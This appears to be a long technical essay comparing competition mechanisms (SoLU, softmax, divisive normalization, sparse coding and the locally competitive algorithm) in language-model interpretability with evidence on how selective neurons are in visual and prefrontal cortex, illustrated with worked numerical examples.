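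The denominator still affects the activations researchers see, because they read them before the LayerNorm. Suppose a unit has a drive of 2 on two different tokens. If the other three units in its layer are at zero, its SoLU activation is 1.42. If one of them instead has a drive of 4, its activation is 0.23, even though the numerator, $x e^x$, is 14.8 both times. Researchers who collect the tokens on which a unit is most active, to work out what it responds to, are therefore choosing them partly by the other units' drives. The unit can look more selective without any change in the network's computation. This is one reason to treat apparent gains in interpretability with care. Another is that SoLU may hide features at low activations.

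The cancellation depends on every unit having the same divisor. If units competed mainly with similar units, as evidence from mouse and monkey V1 suggests neurons do, the divisors would differ and LayerNorm could not remove them, so the competition would change what the network computes. Suppose the first two units of the running example form one pool and the last two another. The SoLU outputs become 3.52, 0.24, 0.50 and 0.50, and LayerNorm turns them into about 1.73, −0.70, −0.51 and −0.51. The second unit now ends up below the third and fourth, even though its drive is stronger, because it shares a pool with a strong unit and they share one only with each other.

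## Sparse coding and explaining away

Softmax and divisive normalization take each neuron's preferences as given. Sparse coding suggests how those preferences could arise, because the model learns its dictionary from images. Its units also compete, but one unit suppresses another only to the extent that it already accounts for the input driving the other. This kind of suppression is called explaining away.

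### Reconstruction error plus a penalty

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, expressed the theory as a cost for the model to minimize. Let $x$ be a patch of an image, written as a list of pixel values. Unit $i$ has an activity $a_i$ and a dictionary element $\phi_i$, which is a pattern of the same size as the patch. Leaving out a scaling constant, and adding a factor of one half that simplifies the algebra, the cost is

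$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction from the dictionary. The second term penalizes activity, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

Olshausen and Field tried three penalties $S$, including $|a|$ and $\log(1 + a^2)$, and all gave similar results. For a given sum of squares, each penalty is larger when activity is spread over several units than when it is concentrated in one. For example, activities of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but the penalty $|a|$ totals 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, and the logarithm totals 0.69 and 0.81. A penalty of $a^2$ would total 1 for both, so it would not favor the concentrated pair.

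The model works on two timescales. For each patch, the dictionary stays fixed while the activities settle at the values that minimize the cost. After many patches, the dictionary changes a little:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\Big\langle a_i \Big(x - \sum_j a_j \phi_j\Big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over patches, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. An active unit shifts its element towards what the reconstruction left out, in proportion to its activity. If a unit is silent, that patch doesn't change its element. Competition therefore affects learning as well as responses, because it determines which units learn from each patch.

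The elements' lengths must also be constrained, or they would grow without limit, because doubling an element and halving its unit's activity gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Olshausen and Field adjusted each element's length to keep the variance of every unit's activity equal.

### Edges from ten photographs

Olshausen and Field trained a model with 192 units on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. The elements began as random patterns and stopped changing after about 400,000 patches. By then most were patterns of light and dark stripes at a single angle and scale, each confined to a small part of the patch. Simple cells, the V1 neurons that roughly add up the light in their receptive fields, have receptive fields of this kind. The match was approximate, since the learned fields were on average 1.3 times as long as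 they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns of greatest variance, instead gave patterns that spread over the whole patch.

Both the settling process and learning contributed to the model's sparseness. Olshausen and Field measured sparseness with kurtosis, which is high when a unit is usually near zero and occasionally very active. Kurtosis was 7 when the elements were still random, which they attribute to the settling process, and it rose to 20 after training.

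Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's receptive field by showing it single spots, as a physiologist might. They found that the fields closely resembled the elements, and they attribute the main difference to sparsification, which makes units respond more selectively. Competition therefore contributes to selectivity in this model, as the argument from biology requires. But they showed the difference in pictures of a few units and did not measure its size.

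The features that the units became selective for depended on the training images. When Olshausen and Field trained the model on artificial images built from a few bright pixels, gratings or small striped patches, it recovered those components. Natural photographs contain many edges, so a sparse dictionary learned from them contains edges too. Several other learning algorithms based on similar principles also seemed able to produce edge filters, so the filters are weak evidence for any particular kind of competition in V1. The model did not explain direction selectivity or the more complicated responses of neurons later in the visual pathway.

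### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) highlights the case where a dictionary has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements then overlap, and many combinations of them can reconstruct the same image. The sparseness penalty selects among these combinations.

Rozell, Johnson and colleagues (2008) described a network that makes this choice, the locally competitive algorithm, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*. The drive of unit $i$ is the match between its element and the input, $b_i = \phi_i \cdot x$. The overlap between two units is the match between their elements, $G_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \phi_j$, which is 1 for identical elements of length 1 and 0 for elements at right angles. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$, comparable to a neuron's membrane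 voltage, and an output $a_i$:

$$\tau\,\frac{du_i}{dt} = b_i - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\; u_i - \lambda)$$

The state moves towards the unit's drive minus inhibition from every other active unit in proportion to its overlap with this one. The output is the amount by which the state exceeds $\lambda$, a rule known as a soft threshold. Once the states stop changing, the outputs minimize the sparse coding objective with the penalty $|a|$, if activities cannot be negative.

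At that point the states satisfy

$$u_i = b_i - \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\,\max(0,\; u_j - \lambda)$$

This is the Hartline-Ratliff equation for the horseshoe crab's eye, with the overlap as the inhibitory coefficient and $\lambda$ as the threshold below which a unit does not inhibit others. The coefficients here depend on how similar the units' elements are, whereas in the crab they depend on the distance between receptors.

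Suppose two units have elements of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.1. If the input is exactly element 1, the drives are 1 and 0.8. The second unit has a strong drive even though its element is absent, because the two elements are similar.

Both units respond at first. With time steps of half the time constant $\tau$, their outputs are 0.40 and 0.30 after one step and 0.53 and 0.34 after two. The first unit's inhibition then reduces the second unit's output to 0.21 after six steps and to zero at the twenty-first. The first unit settles at 0.9, so it inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves the second unit's state at 0.08, just below the threshold.

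The second unit would fall silent at any overlap below 1, because its state settles at $G - G(1 - \lambda) = G\lambda$, which is less than $\lambda$. A larger overlap only slows this, because the two units separate at a rate proportional to $1 - G$.

The network settles there because that state has the lowest cost. With element 1 alone, at 0.9, the cost is 0.095. Using both elements at 0.5 reconstructs the input fairly well, but the cost is 0.15 because the penalty applies to both. With element 2 alone, the cost is at least 0.255.

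Now suppose that both elements are present, so the input is $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. Each unit has a drive of 1.8, and by symmetry the outputs are equal:

$$a = 1.8 - 0.8a - 0.1, \qquad a = \frac{1.7}{1.8} \approx 0.94$$

Both units stay active, although the inhibition between them is as strong as before. Neither element can account for the whole input, so neither unit explains the other away. A winner-take-all rule would have kept only one active.

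### Why softmax gives a different answer

Softmax, by contrast, uses no information about what the units represent. If we add a third unit to the example, with an element at right angles to the other two, and the input is element 1 plus a small amount of element 3, the drives are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The table compares the locally competitive algorithm with SoLU and with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which is low enough to produce strong competition among drives this small.

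| Element | Drive | Locally competitive algorithm | Softmax, temperature 0.1 | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: present | 1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 2: absent, resembles element 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3: weakly present | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |

The locally competitive algorithm silences the second unit and keeps the third, which doesn't overlap with the others and loses only the 0.1 subtracted by the threshold. Both softmax rules rank the second unit, whose element is absent, above the third, whose element is present. A top-k function with $k = 2$ would do the same, keeping the first two units and setting the third to zero.

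Adjusting the temperature cannot fix this, because drives of 1 and 0.8 could come from two similar elements of which only one is present, or from two unrelated elements that are both present, one slightly weaker than the other. With an overlap of 0.8, the locally competitive algorithm gives 0.9 and 0, and with no overlap it gives 0.9 and 0.7. Softmax gives the same output in both cases. So does divisive normalization, unless the weights in its pool reflect the similarity between units.

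Competition in sparse coding removes redundancy between similar units, while softmax competition favours the most strongly driven units, whatever they represent. In a language model, sparse coding would let the units for compatible features such as "verb", "in French" and "legal text" respond together, as long as their dictionary elements barely overlapped.

Inhibition by overlap is also closer than SoLU to the tuned inhibition in mouse V1 and in the efficient spiking network of Koren and colleagues. The biological evidence may support some kind of competition as a route to efficient, selective codes, but not the kind SoLU imposes.

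### A comparison with divisive normalization

*Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, by Yanbo Lian and Anthony Burkitt, compares the two theories directly. For a single neuron with a connection weight of 1 and a non-negative input $x$, sparse coding settles where $x - s = H(s)$. Here $s$ is the response and $H$ is the slope of the penalty, multiplied by $\lambda$. Normalization gives $s = \gamma x^n/(\sigma^n + x^n)$, the same curve as for a single grating of contrast $x$. Solving this for $x$ and subtracting $s$ gives the penalty that makes the two models identical:

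$$H(s) = \sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{s} - 1\right)^{-1/n} - s$$

With $\gamma = 3$, $\sigma = 2$ and $n = 2$, inputs of 2, 4 and 10 produce responses of 1.5, 2.4 and 2.88. The slope of the penalty has to be 0.5, 1.6 and 7.1 at those responses, and it grows without limit as the response approaches 3. A normalized neuron with no neighbours thus behaves like a sparse coding neuron whose penalty rises ever more steeply near its maximum response.

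The match is exact but covers only saturation. The two theories differ in how neurons compete, and a single neuron has no competitors. With many neurons, one can still write each neuron's response to a fixed image at varying contrast in the single-neuron form. However, the constants then depend on the image and on the other neurons' weights, while the penalty in sparse coding depends only on a neuron's own activity. Lian and Burkitt conclude that no straightforward formula gives the sparse coding model that matches a given normalization model.

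The theories also differ in that normalization has no learning rule. A modeller usually sets the neurons' preferences by hand, and the equation describes how their responses are then normalized. Lian and Burkitt wanted a model that learned its preferences and saturated at high contrast, as V1 neurons do. An earlier sparse coding model had not saturated. They trained a network with non-negative responses on patches from ten natural images, using a penalty whose slope levels off at moderate activity and then rises steeply.

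The network learned edge filters, and its units' responses levelled off as contrast increased, for gratings at both the preferred angle and a less preferred one. Lian and Burkitt analysed 37 units whose receptive fields lay well inside the patch and resembled striped patches closely enough. When they removed the penalty after training, responses rose linearly with contrast instead. The saturation therefore comes from the limit on each unit's own activity that they built into the penalty, not from a shared divisor. The result shows that one model can both learn edge filters and saturate, but it does not show that sparse coding predicts saturation.

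In their simulations, a penalty of the form $s^\alpha$ led the model to learn edge filters only when $\alpha$ was at least 1 and less than 2. That fits the arithmetic above, where a squared penalty gave no advantage to concentrated activity.

Their network has no direct inhibition between the coding units. Instead, a first layer of units computes the error $x - \sum_j a_j\phi_j$ and sends it to the coding units, which send their reconstruction back. Matching the error against $\phi_i$ gives

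$$\phi_i \cdot \Big(x - \sum_j a_j \phi_j\Big) = b_i - \sum_j G_{ij}\,a_j$$

which is the same overlap inhibition by another route. Even if V1 neurons did explain one another away, then, they would not have to do it by lateral inhibition. Feedback to an earlier stage could have the same effect, and recordings of responses alone might not distinguish the two.

### What a one-pass encoder lacks

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the sparse coding cost to look for features in language models. The input $x$ is now a vector of a network's activations instead of an image patch, and the researchers hope that each learned element will correspond to one feature. Letting the units settle for every token is slow, so the usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, replaces that process with a single calculation:

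$$a = \text{ReLU}(Wx + \beta)$$

The weights $W$ and constants $\beta$ make up the encoder, which learns to predict a good sparse code. Each unit's output depends only on its own drive, so the formula has no equivalent of the inhibition term $G_{ij}a_j$. If $W$ contained the dictionary elements and every constant were −0.1, the input equal to element 1 in the earlier example would give outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, so the second unit would be active at almost full strength even though its feature is absent.

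Training can partly make up for this, because the encoder's weights need not equal the dictionary elements. In two dimensions, let element 1 be (1, 0) and element 2 be (0.8, 0.6), with an overlap of 0.8. With encoder weights of (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), each unit recovers its own element's coefficient exactly and does not respond to the other element. The inhibition is built into the weights, so neither unit needs a signal about whether the other is active.

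This works only when there are no more elements than dimensions, and in superposition there are more. In the earlier example, three features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Unit A should output 1 whenever A is present, whether alone, with B, or with C. Adding B to the input must therefore leave the unit's drive unchanged, so its weights must be at right angles to B's direction, and for the same reason to C's. The only such vector in two dimensions is zero, and a unit with zero weights gives the same output for every input.

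The locally competitive algorithm does much better with these three features than a one-pass encoder that uses the features as its weights. The features have overlaps of −0.5, so the inhibition term becomes positive and A and B excite each other when both are present. With a threshold of 0.1, A and B each settle at 0.8 when they appear together, and A settles at 0.9 when it appears alone. The one-pass encoder gives 0.4 for each when they appear together and 0.9 for A alone.

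*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. When inputs can contain two or more active features and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinearity cannot always recover the correct code, even where a better method could. The paper calls this shortfall the amortisation gap.

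They also measured it on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding produced codes that correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the other methods' codes did. An encoder with an extra hidden layer learned a better dictionary than the sparse autoencoder, but its codes were only slightly better. The gap in the autoencoder's codes grew in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

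### The effect on interpretability

A more accurate code is not necessarily more interpretable, so O'Neill and colleagues compared three encoders on activations from a middle layer of GPT-2. Each encoder had 16,896 units and was trained on 406 million tokens. For 500 units from each encoder, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what the unit responds to. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the unit. The F1 score measures how accurate these predictions are, with a maximum of 1.

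| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active units per token | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (sparse autoencoder) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One pass with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The algorithm with built-in explaining away had the sparsest code, although the count of 19 leaves out many tiny outputs. Its units were no easier to explain than those of the ordinary autoencoder. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training probably limited its performance, since they had not optimized it for an experiment of this size. The three encoders also differ in both sparseness and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. Still, it does not support the idea that competition by overlap makes units more interpretable. The best encoder has no explicit competition between its output units,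 although its hidden layer could learn to imitate some.

One argument for still keeping the simple encoder is that a more powerful one might extract features that the network itself does not use. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this argument to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to a language model in 2023 work at Anthropic. An MLP layer reads its input with one linear step and one nonlinearity, so it could not directly use a feature that emerges only after 20 rounds of inhibition. O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and MLP layers produce the activations in the first place. Their test cannot settle the disagreement, because being able to explain a unit does not show that the language model uses it.

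Leaving out explaining away also seems to affect which dictionary an autoencoder learns. One-pass recovery is reliable only if the elements overlap little, and Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass autoencoders tend to learn elements that are nearly at right angles. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the element closest to the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the two-unit example, an input equal to element 1 leaves nothing after the first subtraction, so the second unit stays inactive.

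Matching pursuit is greedier than the locally competitive algorithm. When both elements are present, each has a drive of 1.8. If matching pursuit picks element 1 first, it assigns that element the full 1.8 and leaves 0.36 for element 2, although the two should be equal. Later steps can correct this error only if the dictionary contains suitable elements.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 elements and ten active per image, it reconstructed the digits better than four kinds of one-pass autoencoder, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew while the others levelled off. The elements in its dictionary overlapped with one another more than those of the one-pass autoencoders did, but the elements it chose for any one image overlapped less. Many of its most heavily weighted elements looked like whole digits, and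 the method then added pen strokes for detail.

All the one-pass autoencoders except the plain ReLU version also learned pen strokes. One of these used JumpReLU units, which stay at zero below a learned threshold and do not compete with each other. This suggests that training for sparseness can produce selective, recognizable elements without suppression between units, though the images were small and Costa and colleagues judged the elements by eye.

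*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, studies features in a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog". It builds artificial data in which features at the same level overlap while features at different levels are at right angles. Standard autoencoders distorted this arrangement, and matching pursuit preserved it. The test favours matching pursuit because each step looks for something at right angles to the element it has just subtracted. The paper also reports richer features in large vision models, which is more informative about real networks than the artificial test.

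Iterative methods still take a lot of compute. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse coding algorithms could handle the tens of millions of units in the largest autoencoders. In October 2026 the standard tool was still a one-pass encoder. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues again point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) that it may return a suboptimal code.

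They also cite a problem that better inference would not solve. With a fixed limit on the number of active units, the dictionary that reconstructs activations best can have polysemantic elements. The sparse coding penalty can favour such elements too. Suppose features A and B have directions at right angles and always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate units would have a total activity of 2. One unit with an element halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the input equally well with an activity of 1.41, so its penalty would be smaller, even if A and B were otherwise unrelated. That unit would be as selective as either of the separate ones, but a person might struggle to say what it responds to.

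## How selective cortical neurons are, and whether inhibition makes them so

The argument from biology works only if competition helps make cortical neurons selective. Competition appeared to sharpen the units' responses in the sparse coding model, which is a reason to expect that it does. Physiologists have measured how rarely real neurons respond to natural scenes, but these measurements alone cannot show whether competition is responsible, since a neuron could respond rarely for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. They have also blocked or boosted inhibition to see whether the neurons' preferences change.

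### Natural scenes in and around the receptive field

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The animals held their gaze still and watched short movies that imitated what a neuron sees as the eyes move over a photograph, with one patch of the scene lasting about a third of a second before a quick jump to another. The patch either just covered the neuron's receptive field or was two, three or four times as wide. Stimuli in the surround alone don't make a neuron fire, so the larger patches showed how the surround changes a neuron's response to the same central image.

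Their sparseness measure is the Treves-Rolls measure $a$, rescaled and turned upside down:

$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of movie frames. $S$ is 0% for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 100% for one that responds to a single frame, so higher values now mean greater selectivity. A neuron whose responses to four frames are 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an $a$ of 0.73 and an $S$ of 36%.

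| Patch width, in receptive fields | Mean $S$ | Mean $S$, averaging within each fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% |
| 2 | 52% | 34% |
| 3 | 61% | 42% |
| 4 | 62% | 45% |

The right-hand column corrects for the burst that many neurons fire at the start of each fixation, which by itself makes responses look sparse. The values are lower there, but the surround still has a clear effect.

Like $a$, $S$ stays the same when all of a neuron's responses are scaled by the same factor, so the surround can't just have scaled them down uniformly. It must have reduced some responses more than others, or pushed weak ones below the firing threshold. In 36 cells that Vinje and Gallant analysed frame by frame, the surround significantly changed the response on 29% of frames, and suppression outweighed excitation by about 4.5 to 1.

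The surround also made neurons' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a movie as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors of two neurons. A small angle means similar responses, and 90 degrees means no overlap. The average angle was 51 degrees with small patches and 67 degrees with the largest.

This is good evidence that suppression makes V1 neurons more selective during something close to normal vision. However, about two thirds of the final sparseness was already present when the surround was blank, and sparseness did not differ significantly between movies of gratings and natural scenes. The experiment also does not show that V1 neurons were suppressing each other. According to the review *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, there is still substantial debate about whether the inhibition behind surround suppression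 originates in the cortex.

### Half a percent of cells

Electrodes record a few neurons at a time, so earlier researchers had to guess how much of a population responds to one image. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this directly in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*. They used a fluorescent calcium sensor to image 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while showing 2,250 natural images. For each image, an average of 6.0 neurons (0.49%) in the first animal and 4.1 (0.42%) in the second responded at more than half of their own peak.

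Individual neurons were just as selective. On average, a cell exceeded half its peak response for 11 of the 2,250 images (0.49%) in the first animal and 9.3 (0.41%) in the second. One cell had a preference that can be described in words. It responded most when its receptive field covered the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that curve.

These percentages have to match, because both are the number of strong responses divided by the number of neuron-image pairs, added up by image in one case and by neuron in the other. Tang and colleagues take the close match as a sign that selective cells and sparse populations go together, but the percentages would match even if a handful of neurons produced all the strong responses.

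Half a percent is also less extreme than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 for one image and at 4 for each of the other 2,249. By the half-peak rule it responds strongly to 0.04% of images, yet its $S$ is about 0.1%, which means almost no selectivity. Showing more images also tends to reveal a higher peak response, which lowers the half-peak percentage. The half-percent figure therefore can't be compared directly with Vinje and Gallant's 62%.

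The weak responses that the rule ignores carry information. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images an animal was seeing from the activity of its neurons. Using every neuron, the decoder was right 54% of the time in one animal and 38% in the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image, it was right 28% and 21% of the time. It needed the strongest 30% to 40% to get close to its full accuracy. Mouse V1 seems to differ. Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, could reconstruct a natural image from a small number of highly responsive cells, and adding the remaining cells made the reconstruction worse. Some of the disagreement may be because reconstructing an image is a different task from picking it out of a list.

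### Does cortex work at being sparse?

Sparse responses don't show that the cortex is optimized to produce them. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) argued that absolute values of sparseness are hard to interpret without a comparison, so they looked at how sparseness changes. A sparse coding model gave them two predictions: sparseness should rise as the model learns from natural images, and fall if the connections through which units explain one another away become weaker.

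To test the prediction about learning, Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, from eye opening to adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. Sparseness fell with age on all three of their measures, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. To test the prediction about competition, they recorded from three rats watching a film of a walk in the woods under different doses of isoflurane. Light anaesthesia leaves the input to V1 mostly intact but disrupts signals within the cortex and from higher areas, so it should weaken explaining away and lower sparseness. Instead, sparseness rose with the dose. They concluded that high sparseness in V1 is probably a side effect of selective neurons, or an overestimate from studying anaesthetised animals. If they are right, neurons are selective for some other reason and respond rarely as a result, which reverses the causal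 order that sparse coding suggests.

The ferret result is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, simulated a network whose neurons inhibit one another, adjust that inhibition to reduce correlations, and shift their firing thresholds to hold a target average rate. When the thresholds and inhibition started high, activity was very sparse at first and became less so as the network learned. When they started low, sparseness rose. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and with receptive fields like those in macaque V1. In Olshausen and Field's original program, sparseness could also rise or fall, depending on the size of the initial random patterns. A fall in sparseness during development therefore tells us something about the young cortex's starting state, but little about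 what its learning optimizes.

The anaesthesia result is open to a different objection. One of the studies that Berkes and colleagues cite reports that volatile anaesthetics increase inhibition through GABA-A receptors. If isoflurane strengthens inhibition in V1 while disrupting other signals, the increase in sparseness might fit the view that inhibition causes sparseness. The recordings can't separate the two effects. Each electrode also picked up spikes from several neurons, which makes responses look less sparse than those of single cells, although that matters less for a comparison between conditions.

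Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, object on different grounds. They argue that a very sparse code generalizes badly, and that inhibitory interneurons together with silent synapses (connections that exist but do not currently transmit) can provide the fast learning and large memory that people credit to sparseness. If an animal's brain had a separate neuron for each breed of dog, a bite from one breed would strengthen the connection from that neuron alone, and the animal would remain just as relaxed around all other breeds. If its neurons each responded to many breeds, the animal would become wary of other breeds too.

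In Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think*, Jörntell says that a sparse brain could not generalize at all. A code with one neuron per stimulus, which Vinje and Gallant also reject, could not, but a moderately sparse code could generalize to some extent because similar stimuli would still share some neurons. Jörntell's objection is a good reason to doubt that the cortex makes its neurons as selective as possible, but it doesn't show whether inhibition makes them somewhat more selective.

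### Neurons with a preferred and an anti-preferred feature

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, by Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, gives a more detailed picture of selectivity. Their data came from probes that recorded impulses from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, where many neurons respond to textures, curves and colours. The monkeys saw up to 15,000 different images in a session, each for 120 milliseconds. These were very few of the images a neuron might respond to, so the researchers trained a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network model that predicts its response to any image.

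They kept each twin whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with its neuron's average responses to images held back from training. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and ranked the predicted responses.

Karantzas and colleagues measured selectivity by the skewness of these responses, which is high when a few images produce strong responses and most produce almost none. The neurons formed a continuum, with no gap between a sparse group and a non-sparse one. For convenience, the researchers classed neurons with a skewness below 2, the value for an exponential distribution, as non-sparse. These made up a large majority in both areas, with 168 neurons in V4 and 315 in V1. They tended to have a high baseline, firing steadily even when the screen was grey, so they can signal something by firing less.

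Karantzas and colleagues compared the images that produced the weakest and strongest predicted responses in each non-sparse neuron. For many of these neurons, the least effective images tended to resemble one another about as much as the most effective ones did, according to a model of how similar people find two pictures. If a neuron merely ignored everything except its preferred feature, its least effective images should be a random jumble. A V1 neuron's least effective images often differed from its preferred ones in stripe width and texture as well as angle. Simulated versions of the two textbook types of V1 cell did not reproduce this. One type was least active for the preferred pattern with its light and dark parts shifted, and the other had no consistent anti-preferred image.

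Among the 75 test images shown repeatedly to V1 neurons, the one that a non-sparse neuron's digital twin predicted would be least effective generally pushed the neuron's recorded response below baseline. For sparse neurons, the twins identified the best image but not the worst, because the activity of a nearly silent neuron can hardly fall further. Separately trained models, including one with a different design for V4, agreed on which images were most and least effective.

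For each V4 neuron, Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar about 200,000 images were to the neuron's most and least activating images, then fitted a linear model relating these two similarities to the neuron's predicted responses. The model explained 23% of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When random images replaced the most and least activating ones, it explained only 4% and 2%. Replacing either the most or the least activating images made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons, but for sparse neurons only replacing the most activating images did.

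The suppressive feature is therefore a real part of what a non-sparse neuron represents, but the two features together leave more than three quarters of the variance unexplained. This is variance in the model's predictions, not in recorded impulses. The fit was worse for V1, probably because the similarity model captures textures and colours better than simple edges.

Neurons with a high baseline in three visual areas of the mouse, including V1, also had separate exciting and suppressing features. In the monkeys, an image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another, and images chosen from one animal's neurons were effective in the other animal. The neurons in an area seem to share a set of features, and the same feature can excite some neurons and suppress others.

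### Is such a neuron polysemantic?

Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it, though their measurements were not yet precise enough to rule one out. If firing less counts as responding, such a neuron seems to respond to unrelated features, as a polysemantic unit does.

A neuron excited by one feature and suppressed by another is ambiguous in a different way from a unit that responds to cats, cars and paws. A strong response from that unit could mean any of the three. A hypothetical V4 neuron might fire 20 impulses per second at baseline, 35 in response to a concave curve and 5 in response to green dots. A high rate then indicates the curve and a low rate indicates the dots, but a rate of 20 could mean that neither feature is present or that both are and their effects cancel out.

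Such a neuron could easily be mistaken for monosemantic from its most activating images alone, which would all show concave curves. An artificial unit with a ReLU can behave the same way if its learned constant keeps it active by default. Karantzas and colleagues measured how alike a neuron's ten most activating images were, which could also miss an unrelated feature that produced somewhat weaker responses.

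Karantzas and colleagues suggest that these neurons strike a balance between sparseness and capacity. The information that a response $r$ carries about an image $x$ is

$$I(x; r) = H(r) - H(r \mid x)$$

where $H(r)$ is the entropy of the responses, which is larger when the neuron uses a variety of firing rates more evenly, and $H(r \mid x)$ is the part due to noise. Suppose there is no noise. A neuron that fires for 5% of images and is silent otherwise carries 0.29 bits per image. One that is excited by a quarter of images, suppressed by another quarter and at baseline for the rest carries 1.5 bits.

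The advantage depends on how often the features occur. If each appears in only 1% of images, the two-sided neuron carries 0.16 bits, still double the 0.08 bits of a neuron that responds to one of the features, but it has to fire all the time. Karantzas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and note that different neurons could be active for different images, which would keep the population fairly sparse. They did not test whether the brain uses the extra capacity.

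Their study also doesn't show what causes the suppression. Tuned inhibition could cause it, but a neuron could equally fire less because excitation it normally receives has stopped. They matched the overall contrast of the images within each receptive field, but acknowledge that this might not remove every effect of contrast.

### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

The most famous selective neurons are in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.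 Neuroscientists now call these concept cells because they respond to who or what something is rather than how it looks.

Concept cells seem to be ideal interpretable units, but the experiment could not show that each responds to only one concept. The researchers showed each patient roughly a hundred pictures, then tested more pictures of the people or things that had produced a response. If a cell responds to one in 200 of the things a person knows, and the person knows 10,000, it responds to 50 of them, most of which no experimenter will ever test. The Aniston neuron later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. This may mean that the cell has one broader concept, or that it has several.

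Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and following rules, have mixed selectivity. A single neuron's response may depend on the current task, the picture on the screen and a picture held in memory, which makes it hard to label the neuron with one feature. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order, then either recognize the sequence or reproduce it.

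A small example shows why this might be useful to a brain. An animal should press a lever if the rule is A and the light is red, or if the rule is B and the light is green, and not otherwise. One neuron, $t$, is 1 for rule A and 0 for rule B, and another, $s$, is 1 for green and 0 for red. The animal should therefore press when exactly one of them is active. No weighted sum of $t$ and $s$ can do this with a single threshold. Each neuron alone would have to push the sum above the threshold, while zero activity would have to leave it below, so both together would push it further above. A third neuron, $m$, that is active only when $t$ and $s$ both are makes a single threshold enough, because the sum $t + s - 2m$ is 1 in the two cases that call for a press and 0 in the others.

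The neuron $m$ is harder to describe than the other two, but a simple readout can't solve the task without it. Rigotti and colleagues found that the population could support a very large number of such groupings of the 24 combinations of task and pictures, but fewer on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. So the mixed neurons were useful, and not just adding noise to a tidier code.

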